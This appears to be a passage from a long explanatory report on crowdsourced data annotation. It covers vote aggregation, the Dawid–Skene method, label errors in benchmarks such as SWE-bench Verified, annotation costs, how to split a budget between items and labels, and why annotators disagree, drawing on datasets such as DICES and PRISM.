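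Two studies from 2008 persuaded many researchers to use crowds this way. In *Cheap and Fast – But Is It Good?*, Snow, O'Connor, Jurafsky and Ng took five language tasks that experts had already labelled, such as rating the emotion in a headline or deciding whether one sentence follows from another. They collected ten Mechanical Turk labels for every item, more than 21,000 in all, for about $26. On the emotion task, the average of four non-experts was about as good as one expert. On 800 pairs of sentences, the majority label from ten workers matched the expert label 89.7 per cent of the time.

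Sheng, Provost and Ipeirotis, in *Get Another Label?*, studied when a second or third label is worth collecting. They took twelve datasets with known answers, corrupted the labels at random to imitate careless workers, and trained models on the results. Repeated labelling helped when individual labels were poor, but was often wasteful when they were good, because labelling a new item could improve the model more than relabelling an old one. (The next section covers how to divide a budget between labels and items.) Relabelling the items whose labels were most uncertain worked better than relabelling everything equally. The simulated workers made their mistakes independently, so these experiments cannot show how well voting works when real people make the same mistakes.

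Kaskov and colleagues followed the advice to concentrate labels on doubtful items. They began with three labels per picture and requested more until at least 70 per cent of the answers were identical, up to a maximum of nine labels. For the eighth and ninth labels, they lowered the requirement to 60 per cent. A picture therefore needed three matching answers out of three, or else three out of four, four out of five, and so on. Pictures received just over four labels on average.

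Stopping as soon as the answers agree saves money, but it also makes chance agreement more likely. If people answered a yes-or-no question by tossing coins, 86 per cent of items would still reach agreement under this rule. Chance agreement would have been much rarer among Kaskov's annotators, because they had more than two possible answers and all their ticks had to match. Anyone using the rule for a yes-or-no task should require more agreement.

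### Weighing votes: the Dawid–Skene method

Majority voting gives careful and careless workers equal weight. *A Survey on Task Assignment in Crowdsourcing* points out that majority voting can fail when only a few highly accurate workers give the right answer.

Suppose the requester knows how accurate each worker is. One worker, who is right 90 per cent of the time, says a picture contains a dog. Two others, each right 60 per cent of the time, say it doesn't. Pictures with and without dogs are equally common, and each worker is equally accurate on both. If there is a dog, the chance of getting these three answers is 0.9 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.144. If there is no dog, it is 0.1 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.036. The odds are therefore 4 to 1 that there is a dog, although the majority said no. It would take six of the weaker workers to outweigh the strong one.

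The answer also depends on how common dogs are. If only 5 per cent of pictures had one, the odds of a dog would be 1 to 19 before anyone voted and 4 to 19 after these votes, so "no dog" would be the better answer by nearly 5 to 1.

Usually the requester doesn't know anyone's accuracy. In 1979 the statisticians Philip Dawid and Allan Skene published a way to estimate it without an answer key. Their example was medical: several anaesthetists had judged the same patients' fitness for surgery, and nobody had recorded the truth. The idea is that good annotators tend to agree with the likely answers, and the likely answers are those that good annotators give. The method goes back and forth between these two facts:

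1. Give each item a starting probability for every possible answer, using the share of votes each answer received. A picture with two "dog" votes out of three starts with a 67 per cent chance of containing a dog.
2. Treat these probabilities as provisional truth and draw up an error table for each worker. It shows, for example, how often Ana says "dog" when there is a dog, and how often she says it when there isn't. An item with a 67 per cent chance of being a dog counts as 0.67 of a dog picture and 0.33 of a picture without one. The average probability over all items gives an estimate of how common dogs are.
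3. Use the error tables to recalculate each item's probabilities, as in the 4-to-1 example. For each possible answer, multiply how common it is by the chance that every worker would have said what they did if it were true. Then scale the results so that they add up to 1.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the numbers barely change.

In symbols, if T(i, c) is the probability that item i belongs to class c, step 3 sets

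T(i, c) ∝ s(c) × Π π(w, c, l)

where s(c) is the estimated share of items in class c, and π(w, c, l) is how often worker w gives label l to items in that class. The product runs over the workers who labelled the item, with l the label each one gave. Statisticians call this kind of repeated estimation the expectation-maximisation, or EM, algorithm.

A small example shows how it can overturn a majority vote. Suppose Ana, Ben and Cleo label 20 pictures. All three agree on 12, Cleo disagrees with the others on 5, Ben on 2 and Ana on 1. To keep the sums short, we start by treating every majority answer as correct, assume that half the pictures show dogs, and give each person a single accuracy figure instead of a full error table.

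| | Ana's accuracy | Ben's | Cleo's | Picture where Ana stood alone |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First round | 95.0% | 90.0% | 75.0% | 1.4 to 1 against Ana |
| Second round | 95.2% | 88.8% | 71.9% | Almost even |
| Third round | 95.6% | 88.3% | 71.4% | 1.1 to 1 for Ana |
| When it settles | 98.3% | 86.2% | 70.7% | 3.8 to 1 for Ana |

Ana disagrees with the majority so rarely that her vote alone outweighs the other two. That may be right, but 20 pictures are far too few to be confident. The figure of 98.3 per cent rests on a handful of disagreements, so it is less precise than it looks.

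Full error tables need even more data. With ten possible labels, requesters must estimate 90 separate error rates for each worker, but many workers label only a few dozen items. Requesters can instead use a simpler model, such as one accuracy figure per worker, or start with error rates from gold questions. Snow and colleagues started with gold-question error rates, which improved accuracy on the sentence pairs by about four percentage points on average over simple voting.

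The tables let the method give almost no weight to a person who guesses. If someone has misread the instructions and consistently presses the wrong button, the method learns to reverse their answers, which makes them informative. It can also correct for an annotator who finds every real dog but tends to see dogs in blurry pictures.

Many later methods build on this one. Zheng and colleagues compared 17 aggregation methods on five real datasets in 2017, and none was consistently the best. A majority vote may be good enough when workers are competent and each item has plenty of labels. Estimating workers' error rates is more useful when their accuracy varies a lot and each has labelled enough items to show the difference.

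### Items that mislead everyone

All this arithmetic assumes that, for a given true answer, annotators make mistakes independently of one another. Real annotators often make the same mistakes, like the two in the earlier example who both label foxes as dogs.

Imagine a crowd that is 70 per cent accurate overall, but whose members are right 75 per cent of the time on nine-tenths of the items and only 25 per cent of the time on the rest. Extra votes help with the ordinary items and hurt with the misleading ones:

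| Labels per item | Accuracy if all items are alike | Accuracy with 10% misleading items |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 70.0% | 70.0% |
| 3 | 78.4% | 77.5% |
| 5 | 83.7% | 81.7% |
| 9 | 90.1% | 86.1% |
| 25 | 98.3% | 89.7% |
| No limit | 100% | 90.0% |

With three labels per item, the two crowds are hard to tell apart. By 25 labels, the second has almost reached its ceiling of 90 per cent accuracy, and in nearly all the items it still gets wrong, a solid majority of workers chose the wrong label. A requester who used agreement to judge reliability would count those items among the most reliable in the dataset.

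The Dawid–Skene method does not remove this ceiling and can make matters worse. It measures workers' accuracy against the crowd's probable consensus, so the few who recognise the foxes look inaccurate and lose influence. Workers who secretly agree on their answers can gain influence in the same way. The layout of a task can also cause correlated mistakes. *A Survey on Task Assignment in Crowdsourcing* cites research by Zhuang and colleagues showing that grouping several questions into a batch can bias a worker's answers to them.

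More votes are a remedy for only some faults. Harvey and colleagues reviewed 132 publications, interviewed ten researchers and sorted annotation problems into five sources:

- error, where an annotator doesn't follow the instructions
- ambiguity, where the instructions don't settle the case
- impossibility, where the item itself doesn't contain the answer
- subjectivity, where the answer depends on a person's values or beliefs
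- identity, where the wrong kind of annotator answered, such as an AI model asked for a human preference

Extra labels work well against annotators' slips, provided the slips are random. An ambiguous task needs better instructions, and a picture too blurred to judge needs replacing or removing. Subjective answers, discussed in a later section, may not be mistakes. Harvey and colleagues also describe research in which managers treated widespread disagreement as carelessness and refused to pay large groups of annotators, though the next group would have disagreed too if the instructions were at fault.

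Getting past this limit requires information that the first votes did not contain. One approach is to have annotators give reasons for their labels and then reconsider them. *A Survey on Task Assignment in Crowdsourcing* reports that one such workflow, "assess, justify & reconsider", improved accuracy by 20 per cent over majority voting. A single annotator who can explain why the animal is a fox may then change the result, which would be impossible if the requester only counted votes. Another approach is to compare the labels with outside evidence, which is how researchers have found mistakes in datasets that had already passed their makers' checks.

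### Mistakes in finished test sets

In *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2021), Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller used model predictions as outside evidence to check the labels in ten widely used test sets of images, text and audio. They trained models on part of each dataset, used them to predict the labels of the rest and flagged items where a model confidently predicted a different label. Mechanical Turk workers then compared the two labels. About half of the flagged items they checked had a wrong label.

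Northcutt and colleagues estimated an average error rate of at least 3.3 per cent across the ten test sets, and at least 6 per cent in ImageNet's validation set, whose makers had used both gold images and repeated votes. These are minimum figures because a model that had learned the same mistake as the annotators would not have flagged it. Correcting the labels also changed model rankings, as smaller models sometimes beat larger ones that had scored higher on the original labels.

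Using experts does not remove the problem. SWE-bench tests programming ability by giving a model a description of a fault in real software to fix, and automated tests check whether the fix works. In 2024 OpenAI hired software engineers to review 1,699 of the problems. Three people judged each one independently, and OpenAI kept 500 as SWE-bench Verified, which the industry adopted as a standard measure.

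In February 2026 OpenAI published an audit of SWE-bench Verified, *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities*. At least six engineers reviewed each of 138 problems, and another team rechecked any fault they reported. The audit found substantial faults in 82 of the problems (59.4 per cent). In 49, the tests required details that the description never mentioned. One required a function named exactly "get_annotation", so a correct solution that used another name would fail. In another 26, the tests checked for features that nobody had asked for. The remaining 7 had other faults.

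The 59.4 per cent applies only to the 138 problems OpenAI audited, which it chose because its o3 model had not solved them consistently in 64 attempts. This selection favours problems with unfair tests, because a model will keep failing them. If the other 362 problems were all sound, the rate for the full set would be 16.4 per cent. The true rate could be higher, because the audit did not cover problems that o3 solved reliably, and some of those may have tests that are too lenient.

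Even 16.4 per cent is a lot for a set meant to exclude such faults. Three experts can easily all miss an unfair test if spotting it means working out every reasonable way to solve the problem. The later reviewers were helped by a list of problems that a capable model kept failing, which the first reviewers didn't have.

OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, and then audited that too. *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that an automated filter flagged 286 of the benchmark's 731 public problems as suspicious. AI agents examined the flagged problems, and a researcher made the final decisions, judging 200 to be broken. Five engineers also reviewed each flagged problem, and they judged 249 to be broken. OpenAI estimated that about 30 per cent of the benchmark was broken and withdrew its recommendation.

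The two counts are not fully independent. The engineers formed their own opinion first, but could consult the automated analysis before assigning a label. OpenAI also has an interest in the outcome, because these benchmarks rank its models. Still, the faults can raise scores as well as lower them, since some tests are weak enough to let an incomplete fix pass. The best score on SWE-Bench Pro had reached 80.3 per cent, or 587 problems. Even on the lower count of broken problems, only 531 were sound, so the leading model must have passed at least 56 broken ones.

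### What researchers disclose about their annotators

Readers can judge a dataset's labels better if they know who made them and how. In *Who Annotates in NLP?*, Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) measured how often papers on language technology report this. They used an AI model to extract details of 2,667 annotation tasks from 1,603 papers published at major conferences and in one journal between 2018 and 2025.

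| Detail | Share of tasks that report it |
| --- | --- |
| How annotators were recruited | 90.4% |
| Their expertise | 86.5% |
| Number of items labelled | 86.0% |
| Annotation guidelines | 34.1% |
| Language proficiency | 24.0% |
| Training | 18.7% |

The first figure makes the field look better than it is, because a broad description such as "crowdworkers" or "students" was enough to count. Some teams surely trained their annotators without mentioning it, so missing details don't prove that the work was careless. But a reader can't tell those teams from the ones that gave no training.

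The model extracted details about as reliably as a human reader. It matched the agreed answers on 79.9 per cent of details, while two human readers of the same paper matched each other on 79.2 per cent. With that much disagreement, a difference of a few points between rows means little, but the gap between recruitment and training is far too large for extraction errors to explain. The sample may also give a more favourable picture than the literature as a whole would, because Kunilovskaya and colleagues searched titles and abstracts for terms such as "human evaluation", which favours papers that emphasise their annotation.

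Reporting improved between 2018 and 2021, then more slowly after the conferences introduced a checklist in 2022. Papers that create datasets disclose more than papers that use people to judge a model's output. Some checks are rarely reported. Harvey and colleagues cite a search of more than 80,000 language-technology papers, of which only 56 reported giving annotators the same items again later to see whether their answers changed. Repeating items is a cheap way to separate careless annotators from those who consistently hold a different view.

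Even the two projects described earlier, which disclose more than most, leave gaps. Kaskov and colleagues report that 1,138 people passed the exam required for the main job, but elsewhere give the number of annotators as 1,436 without explaining the difference. Luo and colleagues give the pass mark for their video test and the number of people they kept, but not how many took the test. Seven out of ten would suggest that the instructions were clear enough for most people to follow, while seven out of a thousand would mean that hardly anyone saw the videos as the experts did.

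## What a usable label costs and how to divide a budget

A requester can estimate the cost per usable label in advance. It is roughly

C = (w × t × R × (1 + f) + q) / s

Here w is hourly pay, t is the hours each label takes, R is the redundancy, f is the platform's fee as a share of pay, q is the cost of checking each item, and s is the share of the work the requester keeps. The 5.5 cents for the dog picture is the case with no checking and no waste.

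Suppose a requester pays $12 an hour for a task that takes 30 seconds, so each label costs 10 cents. Collecting five labels per item costs 50 cents, a 20 per cent fee raises that to 60 cents, and checking adds another 5 cents. If the requester then discards a fifth of the work, each usable label costs 81 cents, about eight times the advertised price. Raising pay to $15 an hour would lower this to 80 cents if none of the work then had to be discarded. These figures exclude fixed costs, such as writing the instructions.

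### Crowdworkers and students on the same task

*Who is the Pronoun Pro?* (Hartmann, 2026) gives unusually full figures for one small labelling job. Annotators read Reddit comments containing the word "they" and decided whether it meant a group, an unspecified person or one particular person. Each annotator labelled 48 comments, which took about an hour. Seven students in Zurich received 30 Swiss francs each, and 41 people on Prolific who reported English language skills received £15 an hour.

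The crowd's labels cost $40.98 per 100 and the students' cost $68.75. Hartmann kept the work of only 18 of the 41 crowdworkers but had to pay them all, so the cost per 100 usable crowd labels rose to $93.33. This figure probably excludes Prolific's fee, because £15 for 48 comments already comes to about $41 per 100. Each 10 per cent charged in fees would add about $9 per 100 usable labels.

On these figures the students look cheaper, and Hartmann concludes that they were, per usable example. But the two groups did not go through the same selection. To choose whose work to keep, Hartmann dropped people who did worse than chance on comments that needed extra context, then kept the more accurate half of the rest. This left 20 of the 48 people, so about 40 must have passed the first step, and the second step removed half of those however good they were. Only two of the seven students survived.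 Charging the students for their discarded work too makes them far more expensive:

| Cost per 100 labels | Crowdworkers | Students |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Everyone's labels | $40.98 | $68.75 |
| Correct labels, keeping everyone | $59.82 | $85.13 |
| Labels left after the same selection | $93.33 | About $241 |

The crowd is cheaper in every row. Comparing selected crowdworkers with unselected students still makes sense for a requester who needs about 80 per cent accuracy. The students averaged 80.8 per cent without selection, while selection raised a group made up almost entirely of crowdworkers from about 70 per cent to 78.5. But seven students are too few for a firm conclusion, and the difference in accuracy between the original groups was not statistically significant. Hartmann could also pick the most accurate people because the right answers were known, and a requester with only a few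 gold questions would pick less well.

A majority vote among all 48 people raised accuracy to 86.2 per cent. It used about 13 labels per comment, or nearly $600 in pay per 100 comments.

Hartmann's results also show why a requester might pay someone else to check credentials. Crowdworkers who claimed English language skills were 68.5 per cent accurate, and a separate group who made no such claim were 69.0 per cent accurate.

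### Market prices in late 2026

Expert networks charge for finding and checking specialists. AITraining.jobs' *The AI Training Rate Card* covers 3,988 roles that stated an hourly rate on 4 December 2026. For roles open to US residents, the median was $90 an hour in mathematics and science, and also $90 in red-teaming, where people try to provoke a model into harmful behaviour so that its developer can fix it. Medians varied enormously from one platform to another. These are for all roles, wherever the platform hires:

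| Field | Highest platform median | Lowest platform median |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Medicine and nursing | $180 (Handshake AI) | $37 (Invisible) |
| Law | $141 (IXO) | $20 (RWS TrainAI Community) |
| Finance and accounting | $180 (Surge AI) | $18 (Volga Partners) |
| Software and IT | $110 (IXO) | $30 (Rise Data Labs) |

Platforms hire in different countries, which explains only part of the gap. Even among roles open to US residents, the best-paying platform typically offered 4.35 times as much as the worst-paying one for the same kind of work. These are all advertised rates, and what people earn also depends on whether a platform accepts them and how many paid hours it gives them.

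Some advertised rates are even higher. PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026), citing Bloomberg, lists $400 an hour for civil rights attorneys, $170 for specialists in condensed matter physics and up to $120 for software engineers. By comparison, Hartmann's £15 (about $20) counted as very high pay on Prolific.

Customers pay more than these rates, because the network takes a share. According to The Information's *Mercor’s Fast Growth Relies on Biggest AI Companies, Documents Show*, Mercor had gross revenue of $614 million in the first half of 2026, 70 per cent more than in all of 2025. About 91 per cent came from companies that build foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind products such as chatbots. *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年* (茄子, 2026), a Chinese summary of The Information's report, adds that Mercor pays about two-thirds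 of its revenue to contractors. Its gross margin, the share of revenue left after direct costs, was about 27 per cent in 2025 and 33 per cent in the second quarter of 2026.

If contractors' pay is nearly all of Mercor's direct cost, a customer pays about $1.50 for every dollar a contractor receives, so an hour from a specialist paid $90 costs the customer about $135. That makes f in the cost equation 50 per cent, compared with the 10 per cent that Amazon first charged on Mechanical Turk. Mercor forecasts a margin of 46 per cent in 2027, which would raise the price of the same hour to $167. The forecast may be optimistic, because Mercor depends heavily on a few large customers, who can bargain or hire specialists themselves.

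In November, Foody (2026) announced in *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy* that Mercor had raised $750 million at a $20 billion valuation, and described a network of more than five million paid experts. Two-thirds of the half-year's revenue is about $410 million, or $82 for each of five million people. Most of them can have done very little paid work in that time, so the size of a network is a poor guide to how much specialist labour it supplies.

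### Splitting a task between cheap and expensive annotators

A specialist who costs $135 an hour should not spend time on work that a cheaper person or a model can do as well. *Task Decomposition for Efficient Annotation* (Gandhi and Strubell, 2026) proposes breaking a job into parts and giving each part to the least expensive annotator who can do it adequately.

One of Gandhi and Strubell's examples is finding the names of things, such as genes or diseases, in scientific text. An annotator normally has to notice each name, decide its type and mark where it begins and ends. A 20-word sentence contains 210 possible stretches of text, but only 20 words to point at. They therefore have people point to each name and give its type, while a model marks the boundaries. The model needed as few as 100 to 200 example sentences to learn to do this.

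Another example is coreference, working out which expressions refer to the same person or thing. Annotators first mark every mention, such as "the minister" and "she", and then link the ones that match. In earlier timing experiments, marking the mentions alone was almost twice as fast as doing both steps.

Suppose a specialist paid $90 an hour takes 20 minutes to annotate a document, which costs $30. If an annotator paid $15 an hour spends 15 minutes finding the mentions, for $3.75, and the specialist then spends 10 minutes linking them, for $15, the total falls to $18.75. But the specialist still has to read the document, and if reading it and fixing the first annotator's mistakes takes another seven and a half minutes, the saving disappears.

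Gandhi and Strubell give a similar warning about splitting too finely. If a document contains 30 names and there are 5 possible types, asking a separate yes-or-no question about every type turns 30 decisions into 150, each with its own instructions and context to read. They did not test this case. They also leave open whether splitting makes the work easier to check, which matters because if annotators miss a mention in the first step, nobody can link it in a later one.

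### More items or more labels per item

Once a requester knows what a label costs, the remaining choice is how to spread the money. Suppose a developer wants to estimate the average score people would give a chatbot's answers. It can collect scores for more answers or more scores for each answer. With N items and K labels per item, the variance of the estimated average is

V = (between-item variance / N) + (within-item variance / (N × K))

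Between-item variance measures how much the answers really differ in quality, and within-item variance measures how much people disagree about the same answer. Extra labels per item reduce only the error from within-item variance, while extra items reduce the error from both.

Items cost money too, because somebody has to write the question, run the model or take the photograph. A budget therefore pays for N = budget / (item cost + K × label cost) items. Putting this into the formula for V and finding its lowest point gives the best number of labels per item:

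K = √((item cost / label cost) × (within-item variance / between-item variance))

For example, an item might cost $0.40 and a label $0.10, with a within-item variance of 0.16 and a between-item variance of 0.04. These variances would suit a yes-or-no score where people approve of about 72 per cent of answers. The item costs four times as much as a label, and the within-item variance is four times the between-item variance, so K = √(4 × 4) = 4 labels per item. Each item costs $0.80 with its labels, and $800 pays for 1,000 items.

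| Labels per item | Items for $800 | Standard error | Budget for the same precision as K = 4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1,600 | 1.12 points | $1,250 |
| 2 | 1,333 | 0.95 points | $900 |
| 4 | 1,000 | 0.89 points | $800 |
| 10 | 571 | 0.99 points | $980 |

The standard error is the typical distance, in percentage points, between the estimate and the true average. Collecting one label per item wastes more money here than collecting ten. Collecting three to six labels per item costs at most about 4 per cent more than the best number for the same precision.

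Rough estimates of the variances are therefore good enough, and a small pilot can provide them. The pilot needs more than one label per item to separate within-item from between-item variance. If five people label each of 50 items, the average variance among an item's five labels estimates the within-item variance. The variance of the 50 item averages, minus a fifth of the within-item variance, estimates the between-item variance.

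The best number of labels per item can depend heavily on what each item costs. If a company already has millions of unlabelled chatbot answers, another item is nearly free and one label each is best. A photograph in Sony's FHIBE dataset cost about $74 including overheads. With the same variances and 10-cent labels, the formula would give 54 labels per photograph.

The formula also assumes that each label comes from a different person, or at least that no annotator's habits affect many items. If 20 annotators share the work equally and their generosity varies with a standard deviation of 10 points, that alone adds about 2.2 points of standard error. To reduce this error, the requester needs more annotators, not more items or labels from the same 20.

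### Comparing two models

Developers often want to know which of two models is better, and the best way to divide the budget depends on how they score the models. Pandita, Korn and colleagues (2025) studied this in *Forest vs Tree*, using simulations fitted to five sets of human judgements. Their simulated model A gives answers in the same proportions as people do. Model B uses those proportions with part of them replaced by random noise. They then looked for the smallest number of human labels that reliably showed A to be better.

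They used several scores, two of which show the contrast well. Accuracy compares only the most common answers, so a model is right about a comment if it and the human annotators mostly give the same label. Total variation compares the full spread of answers. If 60 per cent of people call a comment toxic and a model does so 90 per cent of the time, the model is right on accuracy, but total variation still counts the difference. With noise making up 30 per cent of model B's answers, the smallest sufficient budgets were:

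| Dataset | Accuracy: total labels | Accuracy: labels per item | Total variation: total labels | Total variation: labels per item |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Toxic comments | 2,500 | 1 | 1,000 | 120 |
| Chatbot safety (DICES) | 1,000 | 1 | 500 | 80 |
| Offensive text (D3code) | 2,500 | 2 | 1,000 | 140 |
| Tweets about jobs, question 1 | 250 | 1 | 250 | 40 |
| Tweets about jobs, question 3 | 500 | 100 | 250 | 240 |

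More items were mostly the better choice for accuracy, and more labels per item were always the better choice for total variation. *Building better AI benchmarks* (Korn and Welty, 2026) draws the same distinction, but also tells developers that the usual one to five labels per item are often too few and that they often need more than ten. That advice suits total variation much better than accuracy.

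The last column is also hard to take literally. A thousand labels at 120 per item cover only eight comments, and 250 at 240 per item cover a single tweet. So few items are enough in the simulation because it adds noise to model B's answers on every item, which means any item can expose the fault. A real model may handle most comments well but fail on sarcasm, and a test with eight comments could easily miss that. The simulations also fix the total number of labels and assume that items cost nothing, which if anything should favour more items. Pandita and colleagues could not afford to collect new data to check their results.

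Other studies disagree in a similar way. *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (2024) reports that one rating per document ranked systems more consistently than two ratings each on half as many documents. *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (2024), however, found that as many as 100 responses per item could be the better use of a fixed budget. The first study had only three ratings per item, so it could not test large numbers.

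A follow-up study suggests that the recommended budgets are too small. In *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*, Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026) resampled real labels instead of generating them from a fitted distribution. In the toxicity dataset, the same people had labelled all 20 comments in a batch. Comparing models on accuracy required 500 labels when the simulation ignored this, and 2,500 when it kept the batches together.

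The follow-up also weakens the rule that accuracy needs few labels per item. One label per item was still best for the toxicity data, but the best number was 40 for DICES and 100 for D3code, compared with 1 and 2 in *Forest vs Tree*. The two studies made model B worse in different ways, which may explain part of the change. A developer would do better to run the simulation on pilot data than to copy either study's numbers, and Korn and Welty have published the simulator's code.

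### When one careful label is better for training

Individual labels can be less certain in training data than in a test set. A model learns from many similar examples, so it can average out scattered mistakes in a way that a test score based on a few hundred items cannot.

A rough rule from learning theory puts a number on this. If mistakes on a yes-or-no task are random, a label that is right with probability p is worth about (2p − 1)² of a perfect label. A coin toss is worth nothing, and a 90 per cent accurate label is worth 0.64. With the earlier prices, $800 pays for one label on each of 1,600 items or three labels on each of 1,143. After a majority vote on the items with three labels, the two datasets are worth this many perfect labels:

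| Accuracy of each label | One label per item | Three labels per item |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 70% | 256 | 369 |
| 90% | 1,024 | 1,018 |
| 95% | 1,296 | 1,110 |

At these prices, one label per item is the better purchase once annotators are right about 90 per cent of the time. Sheng, Provost and Ipeirotis saw the same pattern in their 2008 experiments. If new items are free, this rule favours one label per item even at 70 per cent accuracy. The same $800 then buys 8,000 labels, which are equivalent to 1,280 perfect labels if spread over 8,000 items, but only 860 if each item gets three.

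Paying for more careful labelling can be better value than paying for more votes. One label from someone who is 90 per cent accurate is as good as a majority vote of nine people who are each 70 per cent accurate, so it is worth up to nine times the price of one of their labels.

Labelling each item only once is risky for rare categories. If only 20 of the 1,600 items show a ship collision, a few wrong labels could spoil most of what the model learns about collisions, so those items are worth checking again.

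With one label per item, the requester also cannot measure agreement. Collecting a second label for a random 5 per cent of the items solves this. For 1,600 items, the 80 extra labels cost $8.

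## Who labels, and when disagreement is information

Annotators who disagree about whether a joke is offensive may all have answered carefully. If so, a majority vote discards accurate reports of what some of them think. Requesters therefore need to know why annotators disagree before deciding what to do about it.

### DICES: many opinions of the same conversation

*DICES Dataset* (Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues, 2023) collected ratings of whether a chatbot had behaved safely in conversations with people who tried to provoke it into saying something harmful. One part of the dataset has 990 conversations with 60 to 70 ratings each, from a pool of 173 people in the United States and India. For the other part, 123 people in the United States each rated the same 350 conversations. Most projects of this kind used three to five raters for each item.

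Raters in the second group answered 16 questions about harm, bias, misinformation and similar problems, and a single "yes" meant that the rater's overall rating was "unsafe". Just over 60 per cent of the overall ratings were "safe", 33 per cent "unsafe" and 6 per cent "unsure". Rating a conversation unsafe on a single "yes" probably exaggerates disagreement, because someone who wrongly answers "yes" to 1 per cent of the questions would mark about 15 per cent of harmless conversations as unsafe.

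Safety specialists also labelled the 350 conversations, and their label differed from the crowd's majority in 34 per cent of cases. In 30 per cent the specialists said "unsafe" and the crowd said "safe", and in 4 per cent the reverse was true. With about a hundred votes per conversation, chance explains little of this gap. The chatbot is long out of date, but researchers still use the ratings to study why people disagree.

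### Carelessness, unclear instructions and different views

Oesterling, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability*, separate annotators who misunderstand or botch the task from those who face vague rules and those who hold different values. The causes leave different traces:

| Cause | Typical pattern | How to test for it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Carelessness | Very fast answers, or one label for everything | Show the same person the same item again |
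| Unclear instructions | Disputes cluster around one kind of case | Settle that case in the instructions and relabel |
| Different views | The same people keep giving the same dissenting answers | Check whether the dispute survives clearer instructions |

Asking annotators for their reasons also helps, but it takes time, and people are not always good at explaining their decisions. Oesterling and colleagues instead tried to infer the reasons from the DICES labels. They used an AI model to identify features of each conversation, such as the chatbot changing the subject. They then used an algorithm to search for combinations of features that led a particular annotator to answer "unsafe", and compared these rules with ones learned from the specialists' labels.

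Some annotators misunderstood the task and marked conversations as unsafe because the user behaved badly, when they were supposed to judge the chatbot's reply. Others objected when the chatbot changed the subject instead of correcting the user, and the instructions did not specify whether changing the subject was good enough. Age groups also disagreed about a conversation in which a user argued that the Earth is flat and the chatbot later asked whether they had seen Mount Everest. Millennials as a group rated it unsafe, while older raters tended to find it acceptable.

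These rules are better treated as leads than as explanations. When the researchers tried the method on labels from five AI models, the rules predicted 71 to 83 per cent of each model's other labels. The categories also overlap, because rewriting the instructions to allow changing the subject is a value judgement.

Some apparent disagreement is only missing data. *The Structure of Disagreement in Emotion Annotation* (2026) describes an annotator who gave a main emotion for 184 of 1,677 items. A program that treats the blanks as "no emotion" will find that this person often disagrees with everyone else. Annotators may also invent an answer when they can't judge an item, and an "unclear" button means they don't have to.

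### How agreement filters remove minority views

Many requesters remove annotators who often disagree with the majority. This catches careless people, but it also catches careful people with unusual opinions.

Suppose annotators answer a yes-or-no question about 100 posts, and on 20 of them a minority of annotators holds a different view from the majority. Dina belongs to that minority and answers 5 per cent of the questions wrongly by her own view. She matches the majority view on 76 of the 80 ordinary posts and 1 of the 20 contested ones, for a total of 77. Emil shares the majority's opinions, but he guesses on 40 per cent of the posts and makes mistakes on 5 per cent of the rest. He also matches the majority view on 77 posts, so a filter that requires 80 per cent agreement removes them both.

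Showing Dina and Emil the same posts again would reveal the difference between them. Dina would give the same answer about 90 per cent of the time and Emil about 65 per cent. But if the requester looks only at agreement between labellers, the score rises when Dina leaves, and the data seem to have improved.

The DICES team avoided this by removing 19 of the 123 raters for signs of poor work, such as suspiciously fast answers or the same label for every conversation, neither of which depends on whether a rater agrees with others. Requesters can also check whom a filter removes. In DICES it removed 6 of 29 Black raters, 5 of 30 white raters, 5 of 26 Asian raters and none of the 22 Latino raters. These groups are too small to draw a conclusion from, but in a larger project the same comparison could reveal a biased filter at almost no cost.

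In *The Consensus Trap*, Munir, Mah and colleagues (2026) reviewed 346 papers from 2020 to 2025 on how researchers choose annotators and combine their labels. They argue that requesters produce "ground truth", the labels that researchers treat as correct, through those choices. If a worker such as Dina fears losing pay for an unusual answer, for example, the sensible response is to guess what the requester wants. She might then stay in the pool but stop reporting her own opinion.

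Better instructions can raise agreement without removing anyone, so Munir and colleagues go too far when they also claim that high agreement scores require removing dissenting annotators or labels. Their sample leans towards research on people and society. Three conferences on human–computer interaction, cooperative work and fairness supplied 74 per cent of the papers, while NeurIPS, a much larger machine-learning conference, supplied 18 papers after stricter screening. The review is therefore better evidence of how the problem arises than of how common it is.

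### PRISM and Community Alignment

DICES raters judged whether answers were safe. Developers also want to know which answers people prefer. For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) asked 1,500 people born in 75 countries to talk to models from a set of 21. Participants wrote their own opening messages, received up to four replies from different models and rated each on a slider. They earned £9 an hour and took 70 minutes on average, so their pay came to about £15,750 in total, excluding fees. The dataset contains 8,011 conversations and 68,371 scored replies.

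The models' ranking depended on who took part. Mistral-7b rose seven places among participants in Africa, while Llama-7b fell seven among those in Asia. Rankings from random samples of 100 people were noisy, so some of these shifts may be due to chance.

Kirk and colleagues then simulated panels that each chose one model for everybody. Smaller panels were more likely to choose poorly. A panel of 100 white Americans appeared to do better for the US population as a whole than a representative panel of 100, but it left non-white people worse off. When the most popular model was among the four replies, participants ranked it first only 45 per cent of the time.

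PRISM's models are now outdated, and its data also have two lasting weaknesses. Because nearly everyone wrote different messages, differences between people are hard to separate from differences between topics. The candidate replies were also too similar to each other. If none of the four replies to a grieving person mentions faith, that person's choice can't show that they wanted one that did.

In *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025) tested this second problem by surveying 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each person saw 20 everyday requests and chose among four answers to each, three of which the researchers had selected to express different values. Preferences varied widely within every country, but the English answers of 21 AI models clustered around secular values and self-expression, covering only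 41 per cent of people's preferences. Offering deliberately different answers may make people look more divided than they would be in ordinary use, but it shows what the usual choices leave out.

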